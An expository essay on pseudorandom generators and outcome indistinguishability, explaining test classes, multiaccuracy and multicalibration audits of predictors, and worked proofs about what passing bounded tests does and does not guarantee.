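# Pseudorandomness as a model for guarantees that hold only against bounded tests

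## What a guarantee against a limited set of tests says

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that a stated collection of tests cannot distinguish from a truly random one. The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, and much of cryptography depends on it. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) adapted the definition to predictors, which are functions that give each individual a number between 0 and 1, such as the chance of surviving five years after a cancer diagnosis or of repaying a loan on time. The guarantee is that a stated collection of tests cannot distinguish the outcomes the predictor implies from people's real outcomes.

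Both guarantees cover only the tests in the collection and imply nothing about tests outside it.

### The same coin, random and predictable

Goldreich's primer *Pseudorandom Generators* (2008) explains the theory's outlook with four versions of a game in which Alice tosses a fair coin and Bob guesses how it will land. In the first, Bob guesses before the toss and wins half the time. In the second, he guesses while the coin is spinning. The coin's motion already determines the result, but Bob has no accurate information about it, so he still wins half the time. In the third, he has equipment that records the motion and everything around the coin, but he can't process the readings before it lands, so his odds don't improve. In the fourth, the equipment is connected to a powerful computer that solves the equations of motion in time, and Bob can win much more than half the time.

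In the last version, Bob has the same coin and the same readings as in the one before, but more computing power lets him predict the outcome. Goldreich concludes that randomness is relative to an observer's information and computing resources, and the theory focuses on the computing resources. Two older accounts define randomness as missing information (Shannon) or the lack of any short description (Kolmogorov), and under either one, no deterministic procedure can turn a short random string into a long random one. Under the observer-relative account, a deterministic procedure can do this if the observer's computing power is limited enough.

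### Tests, advantage and tolerance

In this theory, a test is a procedure that takes data and outputs yes or no. Complexity theorists usually call it a distinguisher. A test's advantage is the absolute difference between its probability of outputting yes on data from one source and its probability of outputting yes on data from another. A test class is a stated set of tests. A source fools the class when no test in the class has an advantage above a stated tolerance ε in distinguishing it from the other source.

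For example, a very bad generator might take one random bit and write it twice, so its output is always 00 or 11. The test "is the first bit a 1?" returns yes half the time on both the generator's output and two truly random bits, so its advantage is 0. The same is true for the second bit, so the generator is perfect against a class that contains only the single-bit tests. But the test "are the two bits equal?" returns yes every time on the generator's output and half the time on random bits, an advantage of 0.5.

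To pass a test, a predictor's data must get yes answers at the same rate as real data, whether that rate is high or low. Dwork and colleagues stress this because forecasting researchers use the word "test" for something a forecaster wants to pass as often as possible. One of their example tests compares two groups of people and answers no with a probability equal to the gap between the groups' outcome rates. If the real gap is 0.3, the test answers yes with probability 0.7 on real data. It always answers yes on data from a predictor that treats the two groups as identical, so the test's advantage is 0.3. The predictor fails because it makes the groups look more equal than they are.

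These guarantees require a predictor to match reality. Fairness in the sense of parity between groups is a separate requirement, and such parity may not hold in reality.

### One inequality, two definitions

To define a generator, Goldreich specifies how far it stretches the seed, which tests it must fool and how much computation it may use. Write G for the generator, U(k) for a random string of k bits and U(n) for a random string of the longer length n. Then G fools a class with tolerance ε if, for every test A in the class,

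|Pr[A(G(U(k))) = yes] − Pr[A(U(n)) = yes]| ≤ ε.

In the standard version, the class contains every polynomial-time test, meaning every test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length. The tolerance shrinks as the seed length k grows, and each test's advantage must fall faster than one over any polynomial in k.

The class of tests must be limited when the tolerance is small. A generator that stretches 10 bits to 20 can produce at most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible strings. A test with the full list of those strings always accepts the generator's output but accepts a random string less than once in a thousand times. Every such generator fails that test, so a guarantee is possible only if compiling the list, or doing anything equivalent, takes more computation than any test in the class is allowed. Trying a handful of tests does not help much either. Goldreich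 warns that typical generators in everyday use have at best passed some ad hoc statistical tests, which is no reason to expect them to pass a new one.

For a predictor, write p(i) for the probability it gives to individual i, and p*(i) for the true probability, the one by which i's outcome actually arises. The true probabilities may all be 0 or 1. In that case the world is deterministic, and the definitions work just the same. No auditor ever sees p*. What an auditor sees is outcomes, so Dwork and colleagues use the predictor to produce outcomes too: pick a person i from the real population, toss a coin that comes up heads with probability p(i), and record the result as i's outcome. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every test A in the class,

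|Pr[A(i, real outcome) = yes] − Pr[A(i, outcome drawn from p) = yes]| ≤ ε.

This inequality has the same form as the generator's. Both compare the real thing with an imitation and bound the advantage of every test in a class. Dwork and colleagues point out that the direction of the imitation is reversed. A generator is a simple deterministic procedure that imitates randomness, while a predictor gives a simple random model, with one coin toss per person, that imitates a reality which may be deterministic and very complicated.

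In their starkest case, the outcome is certain for half the population and impossible for the other half, and no efficient test can identify who is in which half noticeably better than chance. A predictor that gives everyone 1/2 then passes every efficient test, even though it is off by 0.5 for every person. So a pass does not mean that p is close to p*. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, make a related point about the usual practice of training a predictor to minimize its error. When the error stays large, the analyst cannot tell whether the world is random or merely too complex for the kind of predictor in use.

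### What the definition promises to groups

The oldest guarantee of this kind is calibration. It rains on 60 per cent of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of rain. Gopalan and Hu show how this helps with decisions. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day counts as a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one counts as a loss of 0.9. Someone who knows the true probabilities does best by carrying the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. The same rule is best for someone who has only a calibrated forecast, even if its probabilities are not the true ones.

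But calibration averages over the whole population. A predictor that gives every patient the overall rate is perfectly calibrated, and a predictor can be calibrated for patients in general while misjudging those with a particular medical history. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues studied two other notions, both defined for a collection C of groups within the population, which may overlap.

Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction to match the average outcome in every group. In symbols, for every group S in C,

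|E[p*(i) | i in S] − E[p(i) | i in S]| ≤ α,

where E stands for the average and α for the error that the definition allows.

Multicalibration requires that within every group, people who get the score v have the outcome at a rate of about v. For every group S and every score v,

|E[p*(i) | i in S and p(i) = v] − v| ≤ α.

The version in Dwork and colleagues exempts scores that very few members of a group receive, as long as those members together make up at most a fraction α of the group, because nobody could check those scores from a reasonable amount of data. Current work uses the terms the same way. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) describes multicalibration as multiaccuracy applied separately to each set of people with the same score, and notes that multicalibration reduces to ordinary calibration when the only group is everyone.

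For an auditor, the difference between multiaccuracy and multicalibration is whether the auditor sees the predictions. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or generated from the program's probabilities. In the weakest audit, the board sees only the file and the outcome. In a stronger one, it also sees the program's prediction for that patient. Dwork and colleagues prove that the audit without predictions is equivalent to multiaccuracy and the audit with predictions to multicalibration, for closely matched collections of groups and tests. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) uses the audit with predictions as its general framework. At two higher levels of access, the board may query the program about any patient or read its code.

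Only one of the two audits catches the problem in the following case. Every patient has an even chance of survival, but the program predicts 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half, in a pattern too irregular for any test in the class to follow. The average prediction is then about right in every group the tests can pick out, so the program is multiaccurate, and a board that sees only files and outcomes finds nothing wrong. A board that also sees the predictions can test for cases where "the prediction was 1 and the patient died". These make up a quarter of the real data but never occur in the program's own data, where every patient with a 1 survives. The test therefore has an advantage of 0.25, which shows that the program's confidence is unfounded.

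### A group that the audit lets through

A predictor can also pass an audit despite a serious error in a group that the auditor checked. Suppose a hospital predicts complications after surgery, and one group makes up 20 per cent of its patients. The group's true rate of complications is 0.5, but the average prediction for it is 0.3.

The auditor, who does not see the predictions, runs the test "the patient is in the group and the outcome occurred". The result is yes with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 on real data and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 on the model's data, so the advantage is 0.04. If the tolerance is 0.05, the predictor passes.

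The general rule takes one line to derive. The probability that a random patient is in group S and has the outcome equals the group's share of the population times the outcome rate inside the group. Subtract the model's version from the real one, and the share comes out as a common factor:

advantage = share × |true rate − predicted rate|.

So the group's error equals the advantage divided by the group's share. In the example, 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2, the difference between 0.5 and 0.3. Dwork and colleagues use this identity to derive multiaccuracy from outcome indistinguishability.

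An auditor can also use the rule to calculate the largest error that a passing predictor could have in a group, by dividing the tolerance by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.05, the error could be as large as 0.1 in a group with half the population and 0.25 in a group with a fifth of it. For a group of 5 per cent the bound is 1, which excludes nothing, since the predictor could give every member a 0 when every member has the outcome and still pass. To keep the error to at most α in every group with a share of at least γ, the auditor has to set the tolerance at α × γ, which is 0.02 for an error of 0.1 and groups of 20 per cent or more.

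Multicalibration is much more demanding because the auditor has to check each score within each group. Dwork and colleagues give a corresponding tolerance of α² × γ / m, where m is the number of possible scores. With ten scores and the same α and γ, the tolerance is 0.0002, which is a hundred times stricter.

Among 1,000 patients, the group has about 200 members, of whom about 100 have complications where the model implies 60. That is enough data that a board counting complications would seldom confuse the two numbers. But the definition concerns tests that look at one record at a time. Small advantages on single records can add up when a test pools many of them, so a tolerance that seems strict for one record may be loose for many. Dwork and colleagues show that, for tests with a given amount of computing and the ability to query the predictor, a tolerance of ε/m on single records is enough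 to guarantee a tolerance of ε against tests that see m records together.

The earlier audit included the test that mattered, but its tolerance was too large. An audit could also miss the hospital's error because it lacks that test, and then no choice of tolerance would help. Suppose the other 80 per cent of patients have a true rate of 0.2 and an average prediction of 0.25. The true overall rate and the model's average prediction are then both 0.26. An auditor whose only test is "the outcome occurred" finds an advantage of exactly 0, so the model passes however small the tolerance.

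### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When someone reports that a system passed a tough audit, the word "tough" may refer to any of three things.

One is the strength of the tests, usually measured by circuit size, the number of elementary logic gates a computation needs. The information available to the tests also matters. If the auditor acquires larger tests, as Bob does once he has his computer, a predictor that passed may now fail, even though neither it nor the patients have changed.

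The two inequalities constrain the finished object but not the effort that went into it, so the optimizer, meaning whoever or whatever builds the predictor, including a training process, may be weaker or stronger than the tests. Goldreich treats both cases for generators. Those for cryptography run in less time than some of the tests they fool, while those used to remove randomness from algorithms may take more time than their tests. Predictors can likewise be larger or smaller than the tests they fool. For audits that see at most the prediction for the patient at hand, Dwork and colleagues prove that a predictor of size on the order of s/ε² can fool all tests of size s. At a tolerance of 0.05, that is 400 times the size of a test, up to a constant factor. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that, with a fixed tolerance, there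 is always a predictor, called a supersimulator, that fools tests polynomially larger than itself.

For the two weaker kinds of audit, a true function that is hard to compute need not make the audit hard to pass. The bound s/ε² holds for any p*, including one that no feasible circuit could compute, and the supersimulator exists "no matter how complex" the true function is. For audits that may query the predictor freely, Dwork and colleagues give evidence that hard-to-compute functions do require large predictors. Sometimes the obstacle is missing information, which more computing power for the predictor or the auditor cannot supply. A genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but does not determine who will repay a loan. Rothblum, in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, adds that the recorded features may be informative about the population in general but poor for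 a protected minority.

This distinction matters when half the patients are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to. Suppose first that nobody can compute which patients are which. A company that gives every patient 1/2 then offers the best available prediction, and the pass fairly reflects that. Now suppose that the company can compute it but the auditor cannot. If the company still publishes 1/2 for everyone, the audit gives the same advantages on the same tests and the same pass, even though the company could have told each patient their outcome. The auditor's results can't distinguish the two situations, which leaves open what a pass means when the optimizer is stronger than the auditor.

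## Proofs about generators: passing weak tests, failing stronger ones

An example that readers can check by hand proves that passing one class of tests implies nothing, in general, about whether a generator will pass tests outside that class.

### A generator that passes every parity test

One generator splits a seed of 2n random bits into two halves, x and y, and counts the positions where both halves have a 1. It sets a bit z to 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. This count is the inner product x·y, so z = x·y mod 2. The generator outputs x, y and z, so it stretches 2n bits to 2n + 1. For example, if x = 101 and y = 111, both halves have a 1 at two positions, so z is 0 and the output is 1011110.

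A parity test returns yes if an odd number of the bits at positions chosen in advance are 1. On truly random bits, it returns yes exactly half the time, whichever positions it uses. No parity test has an advantage above 2^−(n+1) on the generator's output. The proof has two cases.

If the test leaves out z, it sees only bits of x and y. Those are truly random, so the advantage is 0.

If the test includes z, let the n-bit string a mark the positions it uses in x, and let b mark those it uses in y. The test then computes a·x + b·y + x·y, with all arithmetic mod 2. Multiplying out (x + b)·(y + a) gives x·y + a·x + b·y + a·b. So the test's result is (x + b)·(y + a) plus the constant a·b. Adding a fixed string to a random string gives another random string, which means that u = x + b and v = y + a are random and independent. With probability 2^−n, u is all zeros and u·v is 0. Otherwise u has a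 1 somewhere, and flipping the bit of v at that position flips u·v, so u·v is 1 exactly half the time. Therefore

Pr[u·v = 1] = ½ × (1 − 2^−n) = ½ − 2^−(n+1).

The constant a·b may swap the test's yes and no answers, but it doesn't change the size of the gap. Every parity test that includes z therefore has an advantage of exactly 2^−(n+1). For n = 20, that is 2^−21, or about one in two million.

Another test checks whether z = x·y. This always holds for the generator's output. For random bits, z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever x and y are, so the equation holds half the time and the test's advantage is 1/2.

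No test of any size can achieve a larger margin than that. For n = 20, the generator can produce exactly half of the 2^41 possible strings, each equally often. If a test accepts a share p of those strings and a share r of the rest, it accepts the generator's output with probability p and random bits with probability (p + r)/2. These probabilities differ by (p − r)/2, which is at most 1/2 in absolute value. So the generator is almost perfect against parity tests, but it fails a test outside that class by the largest possible margin.

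The test that breaks the generator is the same size as the largest parity test, which does not. To check z = x·y for n = 20, a circuit needs 20 gates to multiply matching bits, 19 to add the products and one to compare the result with z, for a total of 40. The parity of all 41 output bits also takes 40 gates. Parity tests miss the flaw because they can add bits but cannot multiply them. An auditor who reports only the size of the tests therefore leaves out which operations they can perform, and this can determine whether they detect a flaw.

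The large advantage of the test "z = x·y" is a weighted sum of the tiny advantages of the parity tests. There are 2^40 parity tests that include z, one for each choice of a and b. Multiplying each test's answer by 2^−20 or −2^−20, with the signs chosen correctly, and adding the results to a suitable constant gives exactly the answer of the test "z = x·y". Each parity test contributes 2^−20 × 2^−21 = 2^−41 to the advantage, all in the same direction, so the 2^40 tests together contribute 1/2.

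### When a pass carries over to other tests

Fooling one class of tests sometimes guarantees fooling a test outside it. *Paradigms for Unconditional Pseudorandom Generators* (Hatami and Hoza, 2024) proves a criterion for when this happens. Every source that fools the class also fools the further test if the test's value on every input lies between those of a lower function and an upper function whose averages on random bits are almost equal. Each function must be a constant plus a weighted sum of tests in the class, and the total size of its weights, multiplied by the tolerance for the class, must not exceed the tolerance wanted for the further test. The converse also holds, up to a constant factor in the tolerance. In the inner-product example, the weights add up to 2^20, and 2^20 × 2^−21 is 1/2, so the sum of parity tests gives no useful bound on the error.

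The best-known result of this kind concerns t-wise independent sources, in which any t bits, looked at alone, are truly random. Hatami and Hoza give a toy example of two random bits followed by their parity. Any two of the three bits are random and independent, so every test that reads only two of them has an advantage of 0. But the three bits always contain an even number of 1s, so the parity test on all three has an advantage of 1/2.

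Braverman proved in 2010 that limited independence also fools constant-depth circuits, a class of tests that read the whole string. These circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of layers stays fixed however long the input is. For a given depth and tolerance, every t-wise independent source fools all such circuits of size s once t exceeds some fixed power of log s. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, t can be a tiny fraction of the string's length. The result connects to the criterion because t-wise independence fools a test exactly when two low-degree polynomials enclose that test closely enough.

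A parity test still breaks such generators. Appending the parity of a long string of random bits to the string, as in the toy example, gives m bits, any m − 1 of which are independent. This is far more independence than Braverman's theorem requires, so the generator fools every constant-depth circuit of reasonable size, even though the parity of all m bits is always even. This is possible because such circuits cannot compute parity. According to the University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 7* (2023), they cannot even predict it noticeably better than chance. A circuit whose depth may grow with the input can compute parity. For a million bits, 20 layers of two-input gates are enough.

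Generators that stretch their seeds much further can have the same weakness. In a standard construction that Goldreich describes, the seed supplies the t coefficients of a polynomial over a finite field, and the output lists the polynomial's values at fixed points. Any t values are independent, because each combination of them corresponds to exactly one choice of coefficients. But every output bit is the parity of some set of seed bits. If the seed has k bits, then by linear algebra any k + 1 output bits include a group whose combined parity is 0 for every seed. A parity test on that group has an advantage of 1/2. RANDU, a generator once in everyday use, also had a fixed linear relation among its outputs.

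So the inner-product generator fools parity tests and fails when a test multiplies, while this one fools constant-depth circuits and fails a parity test.

A generator that fools only a weak class can still be useful. Goldreich calls a generator small-bias if it fools all parity tests, where the bias is twice the advantage. Known constructions need a seed of about 2 × log₂(m/ε) bits for m output bits with bias ε, so about 80 random bits are enough for a million output bits with a bias of one in a million. Suppose two computers need to check whether they hold the same large file. One sends a short seed and the parity of its file's bits at the positions where the generator outputs a 1. The other uses the seed to compute the same parity for its own copy. If the files differ, the parities disagree almost half the time, and a few repetitions will expose the difference. The procedure uses the generator's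 bits only through a parity, so it does not matter that other tests would break the generator.

### Trying every seed

The generator from 10 bits to 20 failed a test that had the full list of its outputs, and the same kind of test breaks every generator. For a generator that turns a k-bit seed into an m-bit string, the test takes a string w, runs the generator on every possible seed, and answers yes if any of them produces w. On the generator's own output, it always answers yes. There are 2^k seeds, so the generator can produce at most 2^k of the 2^m possible strings, and the test answers yes on a random string with probability at most 2^(k−m). Its advantage is therefore at least 1 − 2^(k−m).

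With k = 40 and m = 80, the advantage is at least 1 − 2^−40, so the test wrongly accepts a random string less than once in a trillion tries. It requires 2^40 runs of the generator, about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tries a million seeds per second takes about 13 days, and a thousand such machines take about 18 minutes. To test many strings, one can store all the outputs in sorted order, which takes about 11 terabytes, and then look up each new string in about 40 comparisons.

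A longer seed makes a generator harder to break, because each additional bit doubles the work of trying every seed, whereas a longer output only makes accidental matches rarer. With a 128-bit seed, a tester who tries a billion seeds per second needs around 10^22 years. According to the University of Ottawa notes, designers aim to rule out tests substantially better than this brute-force search. The inner-product generator falls far short of that aim, because its output contains the whole seed and a tester doesn't need to search for it.

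More memory can also let a test catch a generator that fools weaker tests. Goldreich considers tests that read a string once from left to right with limited memory. Some generators that turn a k-bit seed into a much longer string have been proven, without relying on unproven assumptions, to fool such tests when the tests' memory is some constant fraction of k. But no generator with a k-bit seed can fool tests with more than k bits of memory, because such a test can keep track, as it reads, of which possible output the string still matches.

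### How more data makes a stronger test

The tests so far use a single output. A tester may instead collect q outputs, each from a fresh seed, and test them together. The hybrid argument shows that this raises the best possible advantage by a factor of at most q.

Suppose a test distinguishes q samples of source A from q samples of source B with advantage δ. We can turn a batch of q samples from B into a batch from A by replacing one sample at a time. The probability that the test accepts changes by δ over the q replacements, so at least one replacement changes it by δ/q or more. The batches before and after that replacement differ in only one position. Fixing the samples in all the other positions at the values that make the difference largest gives a test that distinguishes a single sample of A from a single sample of B with advantage at least δ/q.

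So if no test of a single sample has an advantage above ε, no test of q samples has an advantage above q × ε. The proof works only if the single-sample test it constructs is also in the test class. Circuits meet this condition if the class allows them to be large enough to contain the other samples. For algorithms without stored data, Goldreich's proof requires that the tester can efficiently produce fresh samples from both sources.

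How close a tester gets to the q-fold limit depends on the kind of difference between the sources. Suppose some event happens with probability 0.001 under A and never under B. Testing whether it happens at least once in 100 samples gives an advantage of about 0.095, close to the limit of 0.1. But if A is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.501 and B is a fair coin, 100 tosses give an advantage of only about 0.008. Random variation hides most of the difference, and the advantage grows roughly with the square root of the number of tosses.

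For the inner-product generator with n = 20, the choice of test matters more than the amount of data. A tester who picks one parity that includes z and counts how often it is odd across a million outputs gets an advantage of about 0.0004. A tester who checks whether z = x·y on just ten outputs gets an advantage of 0.999, because ten random strings all satisfy the equation with probability only 1 in 1,024.

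Dwork and colleagues' rule for predictors accounts for the same growth by dividing the tolerance by the number of records. Without that division, a guarantee of 0.01 on single records puts no limit on tests that pool 100 of them, since 100 × 0.01 is 1.

### Generators that fool tests larger than themselves

Cryptographers need generators that stay secure against an adversary with more computing power than the people who use them. Theorists call these generators general-purpose, or Blum-Micali-Yao after three of the theory's founders. They pass every polynomial-time test, as the standard definition requires, but run within some fixed polynomial time. A test may therefore run for longer than the generator, for example for the cube of its running time. The designer doesn't need to know who will use the output or how, as long as the use is efficient.

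Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given the function's output on a random input, no efficient procedure has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output.

Half of this equivalence follows from the test that tries every seed. Take a generator that stretches k bits to 2k, and suppose someone could efficiently find a seed for a sizable fraction of its outputs. They could then run the search on any string, feed the resulting seed to the generator and check whether it outputs the original string. The check would often succeed for the generator's outputs and almost never for random strings, since at most one in 2^k strings of length 2k has a seed. This efficient test would break the generator. So a generator that fools all efficient tests must be hard to reverse, which makes it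 a one-way function.

One change makes the inner-product generator fool every efficient test. Let f be a one-way function that maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings and never gives two inputs the same output. The new generator outputs (f(x), y, z) instead of (x, y, z), still with z = x·y, so the tester can no longer see x. Goldreich gives the theorem that no efficient procedure can then guess z noticeably better than by tossing a coin, and he derives the result from it.

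A perfect guesser would let us reverse f. Given f(x) and y = 100…0, it would return z, which is the first bit of x. Moving the 1 to the second place would give the second bit, and n such queries would recover all of x. The full theorem covers guessers that are only slightly better than chance. Proving it takes much more work, as does the construction from one-way functions that may give several inputs the same output.

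A generator whose output is one bit longer than its seed can be used to produce many additional bits. Each round runs the generator, sets aside the last bit of its output and uses the rest as the next seed. By the hybrid argument, after d rounds a bounded test's best advantage in telling the output from random bits is at most d times its best advantage against the original generator, with a small allowance for the computation in the rounds.

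Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle the most famous open problem in computer science by showing that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Hatami and Hoza regard conditional proofs as partial explanations at best, and they note that software developers often use cryptographic generators that lack even those and rest on heuristic arguments. The results about parity tests, constant-depth circuits and limited memory need no assumption, but they cover only restricted classes of tests. Security against all efficient tests remains a well-supported conjecture.

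### Generators larger than the tests they fool

Nisan and Wigderson designed generators for a different purpose: removing randomness from an algorithm. Suppose a program tosses coins and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. If the output of a generator whose tolerance against this program is below 1/6 replaces the coins, the program is right for more than half of the seeds. Running it once for every seed and taking the majority answer therefore always gives the right result, without any randomness. An attacker would try every seed to break a generator, but here that search is the intended use.

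Kabanets (2003) explains in *Derandomization* that trying every seed already takes time exponential in the seed length, so the generator may as well take that long too. It can then use more computing power than the program that uses its bits. This is acceptable because the program and its running time are fixed in advance, and the program was written to solve some other problem, not to look for flaws in those bits.

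In *Pseudo-Random Generators (PRGs) for BPP*, Umans compares the two kinds of generator for an output of m bits. The table gives his figures and the assumptions.

| | Blum-Micali-Yao | Nisan-Wigderson |
|---|---|---|
| Seed length | m^δ, for any chosen δ above 0 | on the order of log m |
| Running time | a fixed power of m | a fixed power of m |
| Size of tests fooled | every power of m | m |
| Tolerance | below 1 over every power of m | 1/m |
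| Assumption | one-way functions exist | some function computable in exponential time needs circuits of exponential size |

The two kinds of generator cannot be merged because of the short seed. When the seed length is on the order of log m, there are only polynomially many seeds, so a polynomial-time test can try them all. A Blum-Micali-Yao generator has to fool that test, so it needs a longer seed. A Nisan-Wigderson generator can use the short seed because it only has to fool tests that run within m steps, and trying every seed takes longer than that.

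The construction starts from a function f that small circuits cannot predict noticeably better than chance. It uses many subsets of the seed's positions, chosen so that any two overlap only a little. Each output bit is the result of applying f to the seed bits in one subset.

Suppose some small test could break the generator. By a hybrid argument over the m output bits, a slightly larger circuit could then predict one of those bits from the bits before it, with about 1/m of the test's advantage. Let S be the subset of seed bits that determines this output bit. Once the seed bits outside S are fixed, each earlier output bit depends only on the few positions that its own subset shares with S, so a small lookup table can compute it. The predictor and these tables form a small circuit that predicts f from the bits in S, which contradicts the choice of f.

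The assumption differs from the one in cryptography. The hard function need not be quick to compute in either direction, and anyone who knows the seed may still need exponential time to evaluate it. Kabanets credits Impagliazzo and Wigderson with weakening the requirement in 1997, when they showed that f need only be hard for small circuits on some inputs, instead of being unpredictable on typical ones. Some hardness assumption is unavoidable, because any such generator yields a function that is computable in exponential time but too hard for circuits of the size the generator fools. Kabanets gives a short proof of this, using the function that checks whether a string is the beginning of a possible output.

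### Which kind of generator an audit resembles

An optimizer with more computing power than its auditor resembles the Nisan-Wigderson generator. The party that produces the data can do calculations that the tests cannot, and the guarantee covers only tests up to a fixed size.

Giving a bounded test more information may not help it, even if nothing is held back. Goldreich points out that some Nisan-Wigderson generators still fool their tests when the tests receive the seed. With the seed, a test could detect the generator by running it and comparing the output with the string it was given, but it doesn't have enough time to do so. An auditor with a system's code and all its random choices could be in the same position if checking them took more computation than the audit allows.

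A Nisan-Wigderson generator stops fooling tests soon after they are allowed more time than the generator itself takes. If it takes time T to expand a k-bit seed, a test can try every seed in time 2^k × T, which is only a fixed power of T. For a general-purpose generator, no fixed power of the generator's running time is enough to break it.

The comparison also has limits. Someone who removes randomness from a program knows how the program will use the bits, but an auditor who approves a system rarely knows everyone who will rely on it. The guarantee covers only those of their decisions that fall inside the test class. A Nisan-Wigderson generator also needs an unproven assumption because it fools every test up to a certain size, including tests nobody has thought of, which is much harder than passing a fixed list of tests.

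An argument by Hatami and Hoza shows that a generator with a short seed can pass a large set of tests chosen in advance. The generator has a table of 131,072 random strings, one for each 17-bit seed, and outputs the string that matches its seed. Any one test accepts about the same share of these strings as of all strings, for the same reason that a large opinion poll comes close to the views of the whole population. If any million tests are chosen before the table is drawn, the chance that even one of them has an advantage above 0.01 is less than one in 100,000, however long the strings are. With strings of a million bits each, the table takes up about 16 gigabytes, yet the generator has only 17 bits of randomness. A tester with a copy of the table can look up any string in about 17 comparisons and will almost never mistake a random string for one of the generator's.

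## Proofs about predictors: how fairness guarantees copy the definition

A fairness guarantee for groups of people can be restated as a guarantee against tests. Each group defines a test that checks whether a person is in the group and had the outcome, and if a predictor fools that test, its average prediction for the group is accurate. Dwork and colleagues also prove the converse, that every test corresponds to a pair of groups. A method from the theory of pseudorandomness produces predictors that meet the requirement in either form.

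### Turning a test into two groups

Suppose a test has two inputs, a patient's file and whether complications occurred. S1 is the group of all patients for whom the test would return yes if complications had occurred, and S0 is the group for whom it would return yes if they had not. A patient may be in both groups or in neither.

For a patient in S1 only, the test returns yes exactly when complications occur. That happens with probability p*(i) in reality and p(i) under the predictor, so the two chances differ by p*(i) − p(i). For a patient in S0 only, the difference is the same with the opposite sign. For anyone else, the outcome has no effect on the test's answer and the difference is 0. Write d(i) for 1, −1 or 0 in these three cases. Averaging over all patients gives

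Δ = E[(p*(i) − p(i)) × d(i)],

where Δ is the test's advantage with its sign kept, positive when yes is more common on real data.

A group's error is its true rate minus its average prediction. Δ is S1's share times its error, minus S0's share times its error. If both errors are at most ε/2 in size, Δ is at most ε. So a predictor that is multiaccurate to within ε/2 on all these pairs of groups fools every test in the class with tolerance ε.

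Suppose the test returns yes for patients over 60 with complications and for younger patients without them, so S1 is everyone over 60 and S0 is everyone else. Suppose also that each group is half the population. If the true complication rate is 0.4 for the older patients and 0.1 for the younger ones, and the average predictions are 0.3 and 0.15, then Δ = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. If the average prediction for the younger patients were 0.05 instead, the predictor would underestimate both groups and Δ would be only 0.025. The two errors partly cancel in this test, so checking each group separately is stricter.

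Translating between tests and groups takes almost no extra computation. Running the test with the outcome set to "occurred" determines whether a patient is in S1. Adding a single gate that combines membership with the outcome turns a group into a test. A class of small tests therefore corresponds to a collection of groups that small circuits can recognize.

For multicalibration, the test also receives the patient's score. Each group now contains only patients with a particular score, such as "patients in S with a score of 0.3", so a test that can receive m different scores yields 2m groups instead of two. Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration to within ε/4 on those groups is enough to fool the tests with tolerance ε. Half of that tolerance covers the rarely used scores that the definition exempts.

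### Auditing, correcting and repeating

To construct a predictor that passes, Dwork and colleagues extend an algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed for multicalibration. It works as follows.

1. Start with a predictor that gives everyone 1/2.
2. For every test in the class, estimate Δ by comparing how often the test returns yes on real records and on records whose outcomes come from the predictor.
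3. If no test has an advantage above ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, take a test that fails and add Δ × d(i) to each person's prediction. Replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1, then return to step 2.

The correction raises the predictions that are too low according to the test and lowers the others. It doesn't require knowing the true probabilities, because Δ comes from outcomes and d(i) comes from running the test.

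The proof that the procedure stops follows the average squared distance between the predictor and the true probabilities, E[(p* − p)²]. After a correction, and before any results are cut off at 0 or 1, this distance is

E[(p* − p − Δd)²] = E[(p* − p)²] − 2Δ × E[(p* − p)d] + Δ² × E[d²].

The middle average is Δ, by the formula for a test's advantage, and d² is at most 1. The distance therefore falls by at least 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ², which is more than ε² because the test failed. Cutting off results at 0 and 1 can only bring them closer to p*, because p* lies between those limits.

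A predictor that gives everyone a probability of 1/2 starts at a squared distance of at most 1/4 from the true probabilities, since none of them is further than 1/2 away. Each correction reduces that distance by at least ε², and it can't fall below 0, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 for ε = 0.05. Dwork and colleagues use a correction half as large, which guarantees a reduction of 3ε²/4 and raises the limit to 133.

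This limit doesn't depend on how many tests the class contains or on how complicated reality is. The proof also shows that these corrections never make the predictor less accurate, measured by squared distance. An organization with an existing model can start from that model instead of from 1/2 and improve it while making it pass the tests.

The hospital model predicts 0.3 on average for a fifth of the patients, whose true rate of complications is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.01, the first correction adds the test's advantage, 0.04, to each of these predictions and leaves a gap of 0.16. Each further correction closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the test passes after seven corrections in total. Adding the whole 0.2 at once, which is Δ divided by the group's share, would be quicker. The squared distance then falls by the share times the square of the gap.

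This larger step matters most for multicalibration. For an error of 0.1, the tolerances calculated earlier were 0.02 for multiaccuracy and 0.0002 for multicalibration. At those tolerances, the general limit is 625 corrections for multiaccuracy and 6.25 million for multicalibration. With the larger step, these worst-case limits drop to 125 and 12,500, ignoring the rounding of scores.

The procedure also needs data, but the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. By a standard bound, about 96,000 records are enough to estimate the yes rates of a million tests to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, and about 165,000 are enough for a trillion tests. The simplest version of the procedure takes fresh records in every round, because the corrected predictor depends on the data already used. In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*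 (2022), Hu, Peale and Reingold replace the logarithm of the number of tests with a measure of how varied the tests are, which can be finite even when there are infinitely many tests.

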